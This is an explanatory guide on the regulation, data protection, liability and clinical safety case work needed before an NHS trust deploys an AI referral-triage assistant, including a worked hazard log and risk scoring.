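STARD-AI, also from 2025, covers studies that compare an AI system's answers with a reference standard, such as a panel's judgement or a later diagnosis. It calls for details of how researchers selected cases and established the reference standard, so it would suit a test like the one in rheumatology.

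Researchers can complete a reporting checklist and still have used a poor method, so reviewers judge the method with separate tools. Foley and colleagues will use PROBAST-AI for studies that develop or validate a prediction model, and QUADAS-2, which assesses diagnostic accuracy studies, for those that only compare an existing AI model with clinicians. A trust can apply the relevant tool to its own plan before the panel starts reading, while it can still correct a badly chosen cut-off or an unblinded panel.

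## Working out which laws and approvals apply, and who is accountable

A good test result does not give a trust permission to use an assistant. The laws and approvals that apply depend mainly on the software's intended purpose, a written statement of what it does, for which patients and for which users. The same language model could power three tools with very different legal positions:

- A letter sorter finds the department named in each referral letter and puts the letter in that department's worklist.
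- A team recommender reads the clinical content of the referral and record and suggests a team to a clinician, who decides.
- An automatic returner reads the same material and sends some referrals back to the GP before any clinician has seen them.

| | Letter sorter | Team recommender | Automatic returner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Likely risk class | None | IIa, unless the maker can show that clinicians do not rely on it | At least IIa |
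| Automated decision in data protection law? | No | Not if a clinician properly reviews every case | Yes |
| Fits NHS referral policy? | Yes | Yes, if a named consultant keeps oversight | No |

### Writing down the intended purpose

For a team recommender in a mental health trust, the statement might read: "The tool suggests one of eight adult mental health teams to a registered clinician, who reads the referral and relevant record before deciding. It is for patients aged 18 or over. It is not for crisis referrals, judging urgency or returning referrals."

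The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Its guidance *Digital Mental Health Technology*, last revised on 29 July 2026, has an attached form for makers to provide similar details and describe potential harms and when in the patient's care staff will use the product.

The law takes a product's intended purpose from its label, instructions and advertising as well as the supplier's written statement, so a carefully worded statement is not enough. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which covers software that transcribes or summarises consultations, gives an example of two products with identical functions, both summarising a conversation between a clinician and a patient. One maker presents its product as help with paperwork, so it is not a medical device, while the other's product is a medical device because the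 maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer elsewhere does not cancel such a claim. A trust should therefore keep copies of the supplier's web pages and sales slides and compare them with the written statement.

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) has criticised this approach because similar technologies may face different rules depending on how companies market them. It also argues that when a product falls outside device regulation, more of the responsibility falls on individual clinicians and trusts. A trust that buys a letter sorter would be in this position, because no device regulator would have set requirements for the product. The trust would still have to meet the NHS clinical risk standard DCB0160.

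### When the software is a medical device

Under the mental health guidance, software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does more than simple processing. It has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task for people whose symptoms are clinically relevant. The MHRA's examples of clinical tasks include triage, risk assessment, prioritisation and clinical decision support. Software that only supports administration, such as booking appointments, has no medical purpose.

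Simple processing covers storing information, passing it on unchanged and in the same order, showing fixed content, and calculations that a typical user can easily check. AI processing does not count as simple.

The letter sorter may use AI to read a department's name, but it performs no clinical task, so it is probably not a medical device. That would change if the supplier added a feature that moved letters mentioning suicide to the top of the worklist. If a letter names no department, the sorter has to leave it for a member of staff, because choosing a department from the patient's symptoms would be triage.

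The team recommender meets both parts of the test, even though a clinician makes the final decision. A searchable directory of local teams and their criteria would probably not meet both parts if clinicians applied the criteria themselves. MHRA accepts in its guidance on voice technology that decision support may fall outside the rules when it only provides reference information. The recommender does more than this because it applies the criteria to a particular patient.

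The automatic returner is a device for the same reasons, and it also acts without a clinician. The MHRA's examples of devices include a product that decides which follow-up tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician's confirmation.

The mental health guidance does not cover an elective single point of access in a specialty such as gastroenterology, but the same legal definition of a medical device applies there. It includes software intended for the diagnosis, monitoring or treatment of disease. A trust or supplier that is still unsure whether a tool qualifies can ask the MHRA.

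### The likely risk class

The risk class determines who checks a device before it goes on sale. The maker of a class I device certifies its own product and registers it with the MHRA. An approved body, which is an independent organisation appointed to assess devices, must certify any device in class IIa or above.

Under the current British rules, software is in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". This includes software that provides decisive information for a diagnosis and software whose maker claims it supports clinicians in diagnostic tasks. The MHRA gives an example of class IIa software that is close to a triage assistant. This AI software summarises patient information and reports the probability of mental health conditions, and clinicians rely on the results to triage patients and allocate treatment pathways.

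The match is not exact, because a classifier like the Oxford one gives a probability for each team rather than each condition. A supplier could argue that sending an 80-year-old to an older adults' team involves no diagnosis, but this argument is much weaker for a psychosis team, because the probability that a patient belongs there is largely the probability that they have psychosis. A trust should expect any recommender that covers such teams to be class IIa.

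A manufacturer can put the product in class I if it believes clinicians will not treat the output as decisive, but the MHRA expects the manufacturer to have evidence for this belief before sale and to monitor use afterwards. The MHRA suggests that the software could ask clinicians to note the other decisive information they used, and flag cases where that information led them to reject the output.

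Much of the appeal of a triage assistant is that clinicians would have less to read. The more a supplier promises this, the harder it is to maintain that clinicians base their decisions on information other than the assistant's output.

### Pending changes to the rules

On 8 May 2026, the MHRA (2026) published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, which would change the requirements for devices before they go on sale. *UK Medical Devices Reform*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the draft as closely aligned with EU rules. In the EU, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and it is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health. A recommender that could delay treatment for psychosis might therefore be class IIb.

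The British draft may not follow the EU's classification of software. Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarised a *Health Service Journal* report that regulatory leaders feared the draft could let a company certify its own chatbot for treating severe mental illness, in the same class as a walking stick. In its July guidance, the MHRA said the legal text for classifying software was still in development.

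In *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, Trotter and Read expected a gap of around six months before the part on market access took effect. Before signing a contract, a trust should check whether the regulations have become law and when each part starts. It should also ask any supplier of a class I product what would happen if the product moved to class IIa, and who would pay for the certification.

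Larger changes may follow. The independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, published its recommendations a year later after hearing from more than 12,000 people. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's concern that makers place many AI products in class I themselves, which leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. The Commission wants a clearer definition of a device and a classification system that addresses this problem.

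The commission also recommends staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision until there was enough evidence of its safety for fuller authorisation. Other recommendations include continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers and public access to safety information about each device.

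These recommendations do not change what a trust has to do now. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) is advisory, and its report promises a separate cross-government response but gives no date. The Commission also proposed wider use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and regulators work through problems with real products under controlled conditions. The MHRA already runs one, the AI Airlock. A supplier that has taken part in the Airlock still needs the certification its product's class requires, because taking part is not an approval.

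### A tool the trust builds for itself

A trust that trains its own classifier has made a medical device. A trust that adds its own prompt and directory to a general model has probably also made one, because the trust, not the model's developer, decided to use the model for triage.

Such a trust may be able to use the health institution exemption. According to RQA's *Health Institution Exemption for General Medical Devices* (2025), the exemption lets a hospital make and use certain devices without the full assessment needed for the UKCA mark, which shows that a product meets British requirements. The hospital must make and use the device within the same institution and not place it on the wider market.

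The MHRA advises institutions to look for a suitable commercial product before making their own. It says those that go ahead should follow appropriate quality processes, keep clear records and tell patients that they made the device under the exemption. The MHRA's *Leading practice guidelines*, updated in January 2026, apply until the government puts specific requirements into law.

The exemption limits sharing between institutions, so if Oxford Health built an assistant and a neighbouring trust began using it, the software would probably no longer qualify. Before they start building, trusts that jointly run a single point of access should ask the MHRA whether they count as one institution.

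### The impact assessment and the basis for using records

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) requires an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. Running a new AI system on large numbers of health records meets this description. The trust should finish the assessment before the retrospective test, because that is when the model first processes patients' records.

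The assessment should follow one referral through the system and state where each copy goes, who can read it and when it is deleted. It should also explain why the assistant needs each part of the record. If a test shows that notes more than ten years old do not improve the recommendations, the trust has little reason to send them.

For a live referral, a trust will usually rely on its public task and the UK GDPR's condition for providing health care, so it does not need the patient's consent under data protection law. The common law duty of confidentiality also applies. Patients can reasonably expect the team handling their referral to use their records for that purpose.

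Training a model on thousands of old records is a different purpose from caring for the patients in them, so the trust needs those patients' consent, data that cannot identify them, or approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. Section 251 lets organisations use confidential information without consent for approved medical purposes, but patients can usually opt out. The impact assessment should therefore treat training, testing and live use separately.

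### When a recommendation becomes an automated decision

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions, with effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The shift makes less difference to triage than to banking or recruitment, because stricter rules still apply to health data.

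ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, explains how the regulator interprets the new law ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making). The rules apply when a system makes a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and no human is meaningfully involved.

The rules don't cover the letter sorter, because it only applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as "letters addressed to dermatology go to dermatology". The ICO distinguishes such systems from those that evaluate personal information.

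The automatic returner falls squarely within them. It evaluates the patient's record and acts alone, and the ICO's examples of significant decisions include refusing access to a public service. Because the tool uses health data, the trust would need one of three justifications:

- The patient has given explicit consent, and the decision rests entirely on it.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with the patient, and a substantial public interest condition applies.
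- The law requires or authorises the decision, and a substantial public interest condition applies.

None of these justifications fits well. Consent would be a real choice only if the trust offered clinician triage to everyone who refused. NHS patients do not normally have a contract with the hospital, and it is hard to point to a law that authorises software to turn away a referral. Even with a valid justification, the trust would have to tell patients about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

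Public law adds another risk. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that if a computer appears to have made a decision that a public body should make, a court might regard this as unlawful delegation. According to Mondaq's *AI and public law*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, accepts that it is not settled whether public bodies may use automated decisions to carry out particular statutory functions.

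The version that returns referrals also conflicts with NHS policy on consultant oversight. NHS England told GPs in an April letter that the new model was not a way to refuse referrals. No trust should deploy this version.

The new law is already in force, but the ICO's guidance on automated decisions may still change. The ICO plans to base a statutory code of practice on that guidance, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

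### Whether approval in seconds is meaningful

The team recommender stays outside the rules only while a clinician is meaningfully involved. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes this as active involvement rather than a "rubber stamp".

Suppose a triage nurse has a list of 60 referrals, each with a recommended team and an "approve" button. She spends eight seconds on each. The ICO's draft criteria apply to her review as follows.

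| What the ICO expects of the reviewer | Does the nurse meet it? |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision while it can still change | Yes, if nothing happens until she approves |
| Has the authority and discretion to change it | Yes, if she can choose another team without asking permission |
| Understands the system's logic, limitations and risks | Only if the trust has trained her |
| Takes the relevant data and factors into account | Almost certainly not |

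At 240 words a minute, a person reads 32 words in eight seconds and would need about four minutes to read the median Oxford record of roughly 1,000 words. The nurse could have read the recommendation and perhaps the first sentence or two of the letter, so her approval would probably not count as meaningful involvement, even if every recommendation was right.

The ICO sets no minimum time for human review, and a quick decision can still be sound. For example, a clinician may be able to decide quickly on a three-line letter asking the older adults' team to see a patient with dementia whom it discharged last month. A nurse who reads a letter before the software shows its recommendation may also need only a second to agree with it. The trust should therefore measure the time between opening the referral and deciding, and log which documents the clinician opened. These logs would also help the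 trust meet the ICO's expectation that organisations record how a human was involved.

The ICO applies its criteria for meaningful human involvement to every decision. It rejects occasional spot checks because the unchecked decisions have no such involvement, so having a second clinician check every tenth case would not solve the problem.

If the nurse's approval does not count, the software has in effect chosen the team. A wrong choice could delay treatment for weeks, and the ICO lists access to medical interventions as a possible significant effect. An organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone if it cannot reliably tell whom a decision will seriously affect, even though some wrong choices would do little harm. The trust would then need one of the three justifications that apply to the automatic returner.

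The nurse's habit would also undermine a supplier's case for class I, because a clinician who approves recommendations without reading the referral is treating them as decisive. The legal position therefore depends on how staff use the assistant as well as its written purpose. A trust should work out how many referrals a clinician can properly read in an hour before it promises to save time.

### What to ask for when buying

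NHS buyers use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a set of questions about a product's clinical safety, data protection, technical security, ability to exchange data with other systems, and usability and accessibility. The answers show whether a supplier has basic safeguards, but not whether its model chooses the right team. A trust should ask the supplier to complete the current form for the version it will install.

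The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes an evidence standards framework for digital health technologies, which has covered AI since 2022. Under the framework, technologies that could do more harm need more evidence. A tool that recommends a team would need much more than one that sorts letters, because it informs clinical decisions. NICE recommends particular products through a separate assessment, so a product that meets the standards is not necessarily recommended.

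Neither document replaces device certification or the trust's own test. The NHS Innovation Service directs both buyers and developers to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, a website that explains which requirements apply.

The contract should deal with the gaps that remain. HTN reports the Commission's view that contracts should state the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both sides, so that frontline staff do not carry the full weight of responsibility after deployment. For a team recommender, the contract should at least include:

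- the intended purpose, the risk class and, for class IIa or above, the certificate
- advance notice of any change to the model, with time for the trust to retest it
- the supplier's duty to provide logs and technical help when something goes wrong
- the supplier's insurance, and who pays if a fault in the software harms a patient.

### Who answers for a misrouted patient

Suppose the GP's letter about the 22-year-old begins with anxiety and mentions the poisoned tea only in the last paragraph. The assistant recommends the community team, and a nurse approves the recommendation without reading that far. Five weeks later, the patient is still waiting for an assessment and is seriously injured while running from imagined attackers.

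The patient would most likely sue the trust. An employer is legally responsible for negligence by its staff in the course of their work, and a trust can also be negligent in how it organises a service. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, covers trusts through a shared scheme, so the nurse would not normally pay damages personally. The patient would have to prove that the care fell below an acceptable professional standard and that this caused the injury. If the psychosis team also had an eight-week wait, choosing the wrong team may not have caused the injury.

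A trust cannot avoid responsibility by describing triage software as administrative. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an A&E receptionist gave a man with a head injury misleading information about how long he would wait. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the trust liable, although the receptionist had no clinical role. A court could apply similar reasoning to software that sorts referral letters and loses an urgent one.

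The nurse is professionally accountable to the Nursing and Midwifery Council for her decision, and the software's recommendation would not excuse her failure to read the letter. But investigators should also ask how many referrals the trust expected her to handle that morning.

The named consultant's position is less clear. When an MP asked for a list of the criteria that staff must meet to triage in the elective single point of access, the health minister did not provide one, but referred to NHS England's letter and said that existing professional and legal accountabilities were unchanged (Smyth, 2026, *Patient Choice Schemes*). Those rules are for elective services, but a mental health trust that names a consultant to oversee triage will face the same uncertainty.

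*Good medical practice*, the General Medical Council's core guidance for doctors, requires a doctor who delegates a task to be confident that the other person has the skills to do it. It would be unreasonable to blame a consultant for every referral that a competent nurse misread, but the consultant could be at fault for ignoring a report that the assistant often missed psychosis. To oversee the assistant properly, the consultant needs its error figures, time to study them and the authority to stop it. If the trust provides none of these, the trust is mainly at fault for the failure.

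The GP is accountable for the letter and for care that remains with the practice. Mentioning the delusions in the last paragraph was unhelpful, but the nurse could still read about them there. Under NHS England's elective model, GPs should continue to alert the hospital to clinical concerns while a patient waits. Hospitals should arrange any tests that their specialists decide are needed, and act on the results.

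The supplier may owe the trust compensation under the contract, and it answers to the MHRA if the device fails to meet the regulations. A patient might also sue the supplier directly. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is uncertain whether software supplied online counts as a product. The AI cannot be liable because it has no legal personality in England and Wales, as Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes. If the trust built the assistant, only the company that provided the underlying model might share the cost.

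Official guidance on these questions is changing. In its October reply to HSSIB, NHS England said it was updating its guidance on clinical responsibility and medicolegal questions in specialist advice. It developed that guidance with NHS Resolution and the organisations that defend doctors. Browne Jacobson reported that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, was preparing a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. Such a statement can influence judges but does not bind them.

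The courts have not yet decided how far a reasonable clinician may rely on a well-tested recommendation, or whether rejecting a correct one could be negligent. If a case reaches court, the trust will need to show what happened during triage, so for each referral it should keep the recommendation, the versions of the model and directory, the documents the clinician opened and the reason for the decision.

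## Listing the hazards and writing the clinical safety case

A trust can defend its use of an assistant more easily if it worked out in advance how the software might harm patients. Two NHS standards describe how to do this, DCB0129 for organisations that make health IT systems and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy them. A triage assistant that is also a medical device still needs this work. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the international risk standard that device makers follow has a different scope and does not replace DCB0129.

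### What the supplier and the trust each have to do

The supplier looks for faults that could occur wherever customers use its software, such as a model inventing a symptom, while the trust looks for ways the software could cause harm when used with its own teams, staff and record systems. Each appoints a clinical safety officer and keeps three main documents.

| Document | Contents | Example for a triage assistant |
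|---|---|---|
| Clinical risk management plan | The system and its clinical setting, who does what, how staff will judge risks, and when they will review the plan | Review after every change of model |
| Hazard log | What could harm patients, how severe and likely each hazard is, and the controls | The assistant recommends a team that has closed |
| Clinical safety case | An argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use, in a stated setting, at a stated time | Adult referrals at one single point of access, with version 3 of the directory |

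The supplier must make its safety case and hazard log available to the trust. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* adds that an organisation can ask for these documents while it is still considering a product. A trust should read them before it signs a contract.

At Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust, the *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2020) makes the clinical safety officer responsible for approving the plan, the hazard log and the safety case, and for checking that the evidence supports them. The officer then recommends whether the system is safe to deploy and reports any unacceptable risk to the executive who makes the decision, who in this trust is the director of nursing.

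Under the policy, the trust may still buy a product whose supplier does not comply with DCB0129 if an executive authorises it, but the trust may have to write the missing safety documents itself. A trust that adds its own prompt and directory to a general model should likewise do the manufacturer's safety work as well as the deployer's. The model's developer is unlikely to help much, since BSMHFT warns that the original suppliers of third-party components have rarely assessed them for use in health care.

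### Standards that predate language models

The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England acknowledges in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they do not adequately address the risks of AI. In 11 focus groups in 2025, suppliers, care providers and safety officers also identified gaps in AI governance and in monitoring after a system goes live. They wanted to keep the standards mandatory, with stricter requirements for riskier products.

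The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A news search in early December found no published outcome, so the 2018 versions still apply. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission on healthcare AI, but that has not changed the text of either standard.

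Although the current clinical safety standards are called mandatory, the law requires NHS bodies only to "have regard to" them, which means taking them seriously and having a good reason for any departure. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects revised standards to be issued under these powers.

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, points out that neither standard defines what evidence a safety case should contain about a model's transparency or its drift (loss of accuracy as patients, records or services change). The Digital Health opinion article *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) claims more broadly that no health system appears to have standards for such failures. A trust can still enter them in an ordinary hazard log. Nothing in the 2018 format prevents a safety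 officer from writing "the model's accuracy falls after a team changes its criteria" and asking for evidence that someone would notice the fall.

### The missing safety evidence for e-RS

Many triage assistants in hospitals would receive their referrals through e-RS, but no provider could show HSSIB that it had met DCB0160 for e-RS. The hospitals' clinical safety officers knew about the requirement. They explained that e-RS was older than the standard and would need a retrospective assessment, and that they had prioritised newer software because they lacked the staff to do both.

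National bodies disagreed about who should do the assessment in general practice. Some told the investigators that each practice needed its own safety officer and file for e-RS, while others thought a network of practices or an integrated care board was responsible.

NHS England has a DCB0129 file for e-RS. The hazards it lists include delays to care, incorrectly processed referrals and loss of service. These apply to the platform in general and do not cover local practice, such as whether a hospital's staff copy e-RS letters into another system by hand or who looks at the worklist during a holiday.

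An assistant connected to e-RS would inherit these unexamined risks. If a referral drops off the worklist after 180 days, the assistant never receives it. If a letter arrives without its attachment, the assistant makes its recommendation without that information. The safety case therefore cannot assume that e-RS delivers every referral complete. The NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* leaves responsibility for clinical safety with the supplier of the connected system and the organisation that uses it, not with NHS England.

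A hospital in this position should assess its use of e-RS before adding a model, at least for the specialty where the assistant will start. It can follow 50 recent referrals from the GP's screen to the appointment and record every point where someone copies, forwards or selects something. It will need to repeat part of this work after the planned e-RS upgrades, which are running late. Some people HSSIB spoke to doubted that NHS England's revised safety documents would be ready before the upgrades. A mental health trust that receives referrals by another route should ask for the same evidence about its own record system.

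### Preparing a hazard workshop

Suppose a mental health trust receives 12,000 referrals a year at a single point of access. It plans to use a general model with a directory to recommend a team for each referral and write a short summary. The software will then file the letter in that team's worklist, where a clinician will confirm the choice.

The safety officer invites a triage nurse, a crisis clinician, an administrator, a GP, a patient, the analyst who runs the record system and an engineer from the supplier. They follow a referral through each step and ask what could go wrong. Then they score each hazard on a grid, such as the one in the safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*.

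| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

"Major" includes the death or permanent incapacity of one patient, and "catastrophic" includes the same harm to several patients. "Considerable" includes a severe injury to one patient who should recover in the short term. Risk scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. A score of 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical, and a score of 2 is acceptable only if reducing it further would cost more than it is worth. A score of 1 needs no action.

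The grid defines likelihood in words, such as "possible" for medium, without giving a period. If the assistant makes a particular dangerous error in one of every 2,000 referrals, the error is very unlikely for any one patient but will happen about six times a year at this trust. If the error could kill someone, the hazard scores 2 when likelihood is judged per patient and 5 when it is judged per year across the trust.

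Both readings also equate the error with the harm, but most errors will not kill anyone. The workshop participants therefore agree to estimate the chance that the stated harm happens to at least one patient in a year. If one in 50 of these errors led to a death, six errors in a year would carry about an 11% risk of at least one death. The participants call that "low", which gives a score of 3.

The workshop also has to decide whether the first score should take existing safeguards into account. *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025), by the clinical safety consultancy Safehand, reports that organisations fill in the "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" columns in very different ways. This workshop counts existing safeguards in the first score, so that the difference between the two scores reflects only the new controls.

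### Eight hazards and their scores

The scores below are illustrative. A real workshop would base them on its own test results and incidents.

| Hazard | Cause | Possible harm | Existing control | First score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral in a routine queue | The letter mentions a suicide plan on page 3, and the software files it in a team's ordinary worklist | The patient dies before anyone reads it | GPs should phone the crisis team | Major, high: 4 |
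| Recommendation to a closed team | Nobody updated the directory when the team stopped taking referrals | Delay, then a severe relapse | An email told staff about the closure | Considerable, high: 3 |
| Referral that no team sees | The transfer to the team's worklist fails, or a "not enough information" result has no owner | Untreated illness leads to a death | An administrator keeps a spreadsheet | Major, medium: 3 |
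| Invented or omitted fact in the summary | The model writes "no thoughts of self-harm" although the letter does not mention the subject | The clinician underrates the risk and the patient dies | The clinician can open the letter | Major, medium: 3 |
| Mixed-up record | Two patients share a name, and the assistant reads the wrong one's notes | A missed history of risk leads to permanent injury | Staff check names | Major, low: 3 |
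| Outage | The supplier's service fails on a Monday morning | A backlog delays care and a patient has a severe relapse | Staff can triage by hand | Considerable, medium: 3 |
| Wording that sways the model | A GP's hesitant tone makes clear delusions look doubtful | The wrong team receives the patient, who relapses | The clinician can choose another team | Considerable, medium: 3 |
| Suspected cancer in the wrong pathway | A GP refers a patient with weight loss and trouble swallowing to the eating disorders team | Late diagnosis and death | GPs have an urgent cancer route | Major, medium: 3 |

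The group then chooses new controls and scores each hazard again.

| Hazard | New control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral in a routine queue | A clinician checks each letter for urgency before seeing any recommendation, and the software no longer files letters by itself | Major, low: 3 |
| Recommendation to a closed team | Each team confirms its directory entry every week, and the software blocks teams with expired entries | Considerable, low: 2 |
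| Referral that no team sees | Every day, an administrator checks that letters received equal letters decided plus letters waiting, and that each waiting letter has an owner | Major, very low: 2 |
| Invented or omitted fact in the summary | The trust removes the summary and shows word-for-word quotations with links to the letter | Major, low: 3 |
| Mixed-up record | The software compares NHS number, name and date of birth, and stops if any of them differ | Major, very low: 2 |
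| Outage | Letters stay in the normal worklist, and staff practise triage without the assistant every quarter | Considerable, low: 2 |
| Wording that sways the model | Before each release, the trust tests reworded copies of the same letters and corrects the prompt if the team changes | Considerable, low: 2 |
| Suspected cancer in the wrong pathway | The assistant makes no recommendation when a letter mentions a listed physical warning sign, and a clinician phones the GP that day | Major, low: 3 |

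The score of 4 for crisis referrals means the trust cannot deploy the original design. The workshop therefore removes automatic filing, although it was one of the features that would have saved time. A training session reminding staff to read to page 3 would be a poor substitute, because the software would still put unread letters into routine queues.

Even the new design scores 3. On this grid, a possible death scores 3 whether its likelihood is medium or low, so a trust can reduce a risk substantially without changing its score. The log should therefore record the estimate behind each score, so that executives can see what the controls achieved. For the three hazards that remain at 3, it should also explain why further reduction is impractical.

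Removing the summary also removes most opportunities for the model to invent a fact. It does less to prevent omissions, since the assistant can quote a letter accurately and still leave out an important sentence. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) gives some idea of how the supplied material affects high-risk errors. The error rate was 12.0% without reference material, 2.6% with clean evidence, 3.5% with evidence containing a conflict, and around 10% when the system had to retrieve the evidence itself.

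These results favour putting the complete local directory into the prompt over letting the model search for relevant entries. They are less reassuring about a team that has closed but is still listed, because the prompt may contain nothing that contradicts the outdated entry. The model's stated confidence would not give much warning either. In the most elaborate retrieval set-up, it averaged 93.0 for high-risk errors and 96.8 for correct answers.

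A person may cause the record mix-up. HSSIB saw administrators copying and pasting referral information between systems, and staff told its investigators that manual steps created "opportunities for error". If an administrator pastes one patient's letter into another's record, a check that compares only the identifiers attached to the two records would miss the error. The software should also look for identifiers in the text of the letter.

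Suspected cancer would need more attention in an elective specialty such as gastroenterology. The rule that keeps urgent suspected cancer referrals out of the elective single point of access depends on the referral's label, so it cannot catch a cancer that the GP did not suspect or referred routinely. If a local pathway requires GPs to seek advice and guidance before referring some possible cancers, as in the melanoma case reported to HSSIB, the trust should correct the pathway before automating any part of it.

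### What only local staff could add

The supplier could have listed invented facts, mixed-up records, outages, the effects of wording and "directory out of date" as hazards without knowing anything about the trust. But it could not have known, as the perinatal team's administrator would, that the team's inbox still accepts letters when the team pauses referrals and that nobody reads them.

The crisis clinician might add that GPs in one town write letters after six in the evening because they cannot get through to the crisis line. The existing control, "GPs should phone", then fails when the fewest staff are reading letters. The triage administrator might say that the one colleague who chases referrals without an owner does not work on Fridays.

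Some of the most useful controls may not appear in any procedure. HSSIB found staff sending themselves reminders and keeping spreadsheets outside e-RS because they were afraid of losing track of patients. A project team may mistake such a spreadsheet for duplicate work and scrap it when the assistant is introduced, removing the only check that was catching lost referrals. Chasing by patients is also a control, because in some cases it was the only reason a service discovered a delayed reply. Fewer patients may chase if the trust starts sending automatic messages that a referral is "being processed".

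This is one reason to include a patient in this work. Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, argues in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* that patients should be part of the safety framework.

### Arguing that no urgent referral waits longer

A hazard log lists what could go wrong. In the safety case, the trust has to argue that the controls are good enough. It can start with the claim that no urgent referral waits longer because of the assistant, since a GP would care about that.

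In this claim, "urgent" should mean that a clinician who read the whole letter would want someone to act within two working days, whether or not the GP marked the referral urgent. "Longer" should mean longer than the same referral would have waited without the assistant. The argument depends on four statements.

| Statement | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Letters reach a clinician as soon as they did before | Arrival and opening times, including during a simulated outage | Busy and quiet weeks differ |
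| The assistant cannot change the order of the worklist | Tests with letters that should produce different recommendations | An update could change this |
| Clinicians recognise as many urgent letters as before | A comparison of their decisions before and after the assistant arrives | Nobody may discover the letters they miss |
| Urgent patients are not sent to the wrong team more often | Errors among urgent cases in the test on past referrals, and the time teams take to redirect them | Past cases do not show how clinicians respond to a wrong recommendation |

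Small delays can make the claim false as worded. If reading each recommendation adds 30 seconds and a nurse triages 50 letters in a day, she reaches the last letter 25 minutes later. That is unlikely to harm a patient who needs action within two days, but the letter has still waited longer. Checking all new letters for urgency at the start of the day, before opening the assistant, would avoid this.

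A trial also cannot prove that no urgent referral will be delayed. If the trust follows 300 urgent referrals and finds none delayed, the true rate of delay could still be as high as about 1%. If a tenth of its 12,000 annual referrals are urgent, that would be 12 patients a year. The trust should either claim that delays are rarer than a stated figure or rely on design features it can test directly, such as the worklist keeping its order whatever the assistant recommends.

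The clinician's check for urgency is the weakest safeguard. The nurse does it before seeing the assistant's recommendation, so the assistant cannot influence it directly, but a nurse who knows that software will read all three pages of a letter may start to skim them. The test on past referrals cannot measure this effect because no clinician was working with the assistant. A second clinician could reread random samples of the letters the nurse marked routine before and after launch, and count how many were urgent. Until the trust has that comparison, the safety case should describe it as an assumption that the check will work as well after launch as it did before.

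### Paperwork and "a clinician will check"

Critics of the present system have found that some safety documents are missing and others do little. Researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England and received 204 replies. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that more than 10,000 digital health technologies, 70% of those the organisations listed, had no documented safety assurance. Only 6.4% of the organisations said all their technologies were fully assured.

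In a later analysis, summarised in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026), Roy-Highley and colleagues conclude that NHS organisations are "systematically failing to comply". The study did not cover primary care, as EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* notes, so compliance there may be better or worse.

Flashman writes that organisations have reduced the standards to a documentation exercise done to satisfy procurement. Having the documents does not show that the hazards are controlled. A safety officer who receives a hazard log the week before launch can correct its wording but will find it hard to get a feature such as automatic filing removed.

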